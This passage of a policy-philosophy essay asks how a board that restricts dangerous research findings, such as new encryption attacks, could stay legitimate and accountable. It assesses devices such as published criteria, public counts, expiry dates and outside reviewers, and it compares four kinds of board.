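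Immanuel Kant's older test leads to similar conclusions. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it couldn't be public. Police can pass this test while keeping the date of a raid secret, because they can openly admit that they carry out surprise raids. A board could also openly admit that it withholds cheap methods of attack until defenders have had time to prepare, but not that it withholds flaws for as long as one of its members is exploiting them.

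But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that the result depends on how generally the principle is worded. A rule such as "We withhold whatever is too dangerous" could be fully public and still rule out almost nothing. The public rules have to be specific enough that some restrictions would clearly break them.

Even when the rules for secrecy are public, people can't foresee every secret kept under them. Pozen calls a secret *shallow* if the public knows that something is being withheld and can roughly guess what it is, and *deep* if the public doesn't know the secret exists. During the Second World War, Americans knew that the government had military secrets, but few could have guessed that these included radiation experiments on people. Nobody can meaningfully consent to a secret like that in advance. A board could keep most of its secrets shallow by publishing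 a notice of each restriction, though the notice itself may give an attacker a hint.

### What outsiders still can't judge

Good public rules justify having a board, but they don't show that the board was right to restrict a particular paper. An outsider could judge that only by knowing what the attack costs, whether attackers already have it, and whether a redacted version would have revealed it. Anyone who knew all that would know most of what the paper says. There are seven partial solutions to this problem.

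**Published criteria** let outsiders know what the board may restrict, but the board can evade them by interpreting them in unexpected ways. Pozen describes how the George W. Bush administration secretly concluded that laws against torture didn't bind the president in wartime, while the text the public could read stayed the same. Mokrosinska describes a slower danger in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), an essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog. Once officials may set openness aside whenever a threat is serious enough, each new kind of threat becomes an argument for lowering the threshold. A board should therefore also publish its interpretations, such as what it currently counts as a cheap attack.

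**Public counts** show how often the board restricts findings, but they are hard to interpret. If laboratories submitted 40 findings and the board restricted 38, the board may be too strict, or the laboratories may have submitted only their most hazardous findings. Figures from the US court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents are hard to interpret for the same reason. Pozen notes that the public was guaranteed only total figures, and that many critics called the court a "rubber stamp" because it approved nearly every request. The government could answer that its lawyers drop weak requests before they reach the court.

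A board can also keep its count of formal orders low by making informal requests. The Trump administration's request that companies pause their encryption work would not have appeared in such a count. Frequent counts can reveal individual orders, because if the total rises by one in the week that a laboratory cancels a talk, people will guess that the board ordered the cancellation.

**Summary reasons** let a board tell outsiders which harm it feared and which rule it applied. The board can most easily evade this by using a stock phrase that would fit any paper. The reasons can also be wrong. Chinen recalls that the American case for invading Iraq in 2003 rested partly on classified information, and that its two main claims, about Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, turned out to be false.

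Sometimes even an honest reason for secrecy would reveal the secret. American agencies then give a *Glomar response*, refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is defensible if the public has debated the permitted grounds for refusal beforehand and someone checks how officials use them. A board could include these refusals in its annual count so that outsiders would notice if they became routine.

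With an **expiry date**, everyone knows when the board must defend a restriction again. The board could evade this by renewing the restriction every time. The British government used a veto meant for exceptional cases to withhold Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. Mokrosinska quotes the Information Commissioner's worry that the most significant minutes would always count as exceptional and stay hidden for thirty years. To make repeated renewal harder, a board could require more votes for each renewal than for the last.

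Restrictions can also remain in force after the information they protect becomes public. After WikiLeaks published thousands of American diplomatic cables, the US government insisted they were still classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy and Classification* quotes an official's complaint that "my grandmother would be allowed to access the cables, but not me". Rules like that make people doubt the whole system, so a restriction should end early if the finding becomes public.

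**A cleared reviewer from outside the board** serves the same purpose as the buyer's mechanic. She reads the file and publishes only her verdict. This is the strongest of the seven devices because she can compare the board's reasons with the paper while the paper is still secret.

The UN Security Council keeps a sanctions list of people it links to Islamic State and al-Qaida. In 2006, Buchanan and Keohane gave such blacklists as an example of global rules that can harm individuals. The Council later created an Ombudsperson to review petitions from people on the list. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing someone, that person is removed unless the committee in charge unanimously rejects the recommendation or the case goes to the Council. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) reports that it had accepted 111 petitions by 26 September 2024. The office does its own research and normally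 keeps petitioners' names confidential while it considers their cases.

Governments can weaken this kind of review by choosing a friendly reviewer or holding back evidence. Petitions also come only from people who know they have something to complain about. A water company, for example, can't challenge a restriction it has never heard of. A board's reviewer should therefore pick some cases at random. If a tenth of the restrictions were unjustified and she could recognise them, she would find at least one in a random sample of twenty about 88% of the time.

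**Later release of the file** reveals the most, but too late to help anyone the decision harmed. Board members can evade it by writing little down or by keeping the file secret for longer. If a method still works on old equipment decades later, there may never be a safe date to release the file.

Hindsight can also mislead, because a reckless board could be lucky and a careful one could make a reasonable mistake. Mokrosinska borrows a distinction from the philosopher David Owen between *justification*, which requires reasons available before the act, and *vindication*, which means that, all things considered, people have no reason to regret the act afterwards. The file should therefore record what the members knew when they voted, and a hash given out at the start would show that nobody had altered the record since.

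**A right of reply** reveals little when the person replying is the researcher, who already knows the finding. She may be the only person outside the board who can say that it has misunderstood her method, or that half of the method is already published. An affected state can't comment on the method, but it can explain how the restriction will harm it. Both replies would be useless if the board heard them after it had decided, and the state couldn't reply at all if the board never told it that there was a decision to reply to. Pozen finds the same weakness in freedom-of-information laws, which help only people who know enough to ask for the right document.

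### Four kinds of board

The ratings below are rough judgments about typical designs. Participation comes from Scharpf, and comparative benefit covers his interest in results.

| Standard | Council of leading powers | Regionally balanced state board | Expert committee | Developer, alone or under one government's orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of democratic states | Weak | Strong | Fair | Weak |
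| Participation of those affected | Weak | Fair | Fair | Weak |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Fair | Strong | Fair | Fair |
| Comparative benefit | Strong | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Institutional integrity | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak |
| Openness to challenge | Weak | Fair | Strong | Weak |

A council like the one in the draft treaty does best on benefit, because it is small and fast and has authority over most of the laboratories that matter. It is weak on consent and openness, because other states agree once, when they join, and then have no vote and nowhere to appeal. The council could warn everyone at risk but would not have to, so it rates only fair on moral acceptability. On integrity, it helps that the two members would watch each other for cheating, but both might quietly benefit from the same unrepaired flaw. Buchanan and Keohane complain that the World Bank has been highly accountable,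 but to its biggest donors. The council would have the same defect, because each member would answer mainly to the other.

On a regionally balanced board, many democracies would have a vote, and they could withdraw their consent by leaving. Countries exposed to the hazard would hold some of the seats and would be unlikely to vote against warning themselves, so the board does well on moral acceptability. Participation is only middling, because many countries would be waiting for a seat and some governments with seats don't represent their people. The benefit is smaller than the council's because 35 governments would leak more and argue longer. Integrity suffers if board members vote with their allies instead of on the finding. Countries without seats could complain at a general conference, but they wouldn't have seen the file.

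An expert committee gets its consent indirectly, through the governments that appoint it. Its participation rating is based on including a few lay members, such as the water engineer from Nairobi, and would be weak without them. Experts judge the technical questions well, but they can usually only advise, not make anyone keep the secret or send the warning, which limits both their benefit and their moral rating. Their integrity rating is only fair because they depend on whoever funds or clears them, as in the 2012 bird flu vote. They score highest on openness because a committee could adopt Navaie's signed reasons, public log and second hearing, which governments would probably resist.

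The developer scores worst. If it acts alone, no state has consented to its decision, and if it follows orders, only one has. People abroad take no part in the decision. Its moral rating is "fair" because developers and governments sometimes warn people, as the NSA did in December 2026. Its benefit rating is also "fair" because it is fast and understands the finding better than anyone, but has no reliable way to reach defenders in other countries. Its integrity rating is "weak" because it writes its own promises and can rewrite them. Someone who objects can lobby the company or perhaps sue in an American court.

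The developer has a good defence for keeping quiet about its own discovery, though. Legitimacy, in Buchanan and Keohane's sense, is a right to rule, and a company that keeps quiet isn't ruling anyone. Researchers have long been free to withhold their findings without the consent of democratic states. But this defence doesn't cover a government that orders other laboratories to keep quiet too, or a company that knows of a danger to other people's water supply and tells nobody.

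A government giving orders has a different defence. Buchanan and Keohane accept that a body can fail some of their tests and still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, doing without it would be bad enough, and it is able and willing to correct its faults. The first two conditions arguably held in December 2026. No international board existed to take the encryption findings, and setting one up would have taken years. Publishing the methods could have exposed systems that had not yet been repaired. An elected government also answers at least to its own voters.

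The third condition is less clearly met. The secrecy still has no end date. The British official who vouched for the discovery, much as an outside reviewer would, came from an agency the NSA had chosen to brief. It would not take a treaty to set a date for reconsidering the restriction and to let a reviewer chosen by other governments read the file.
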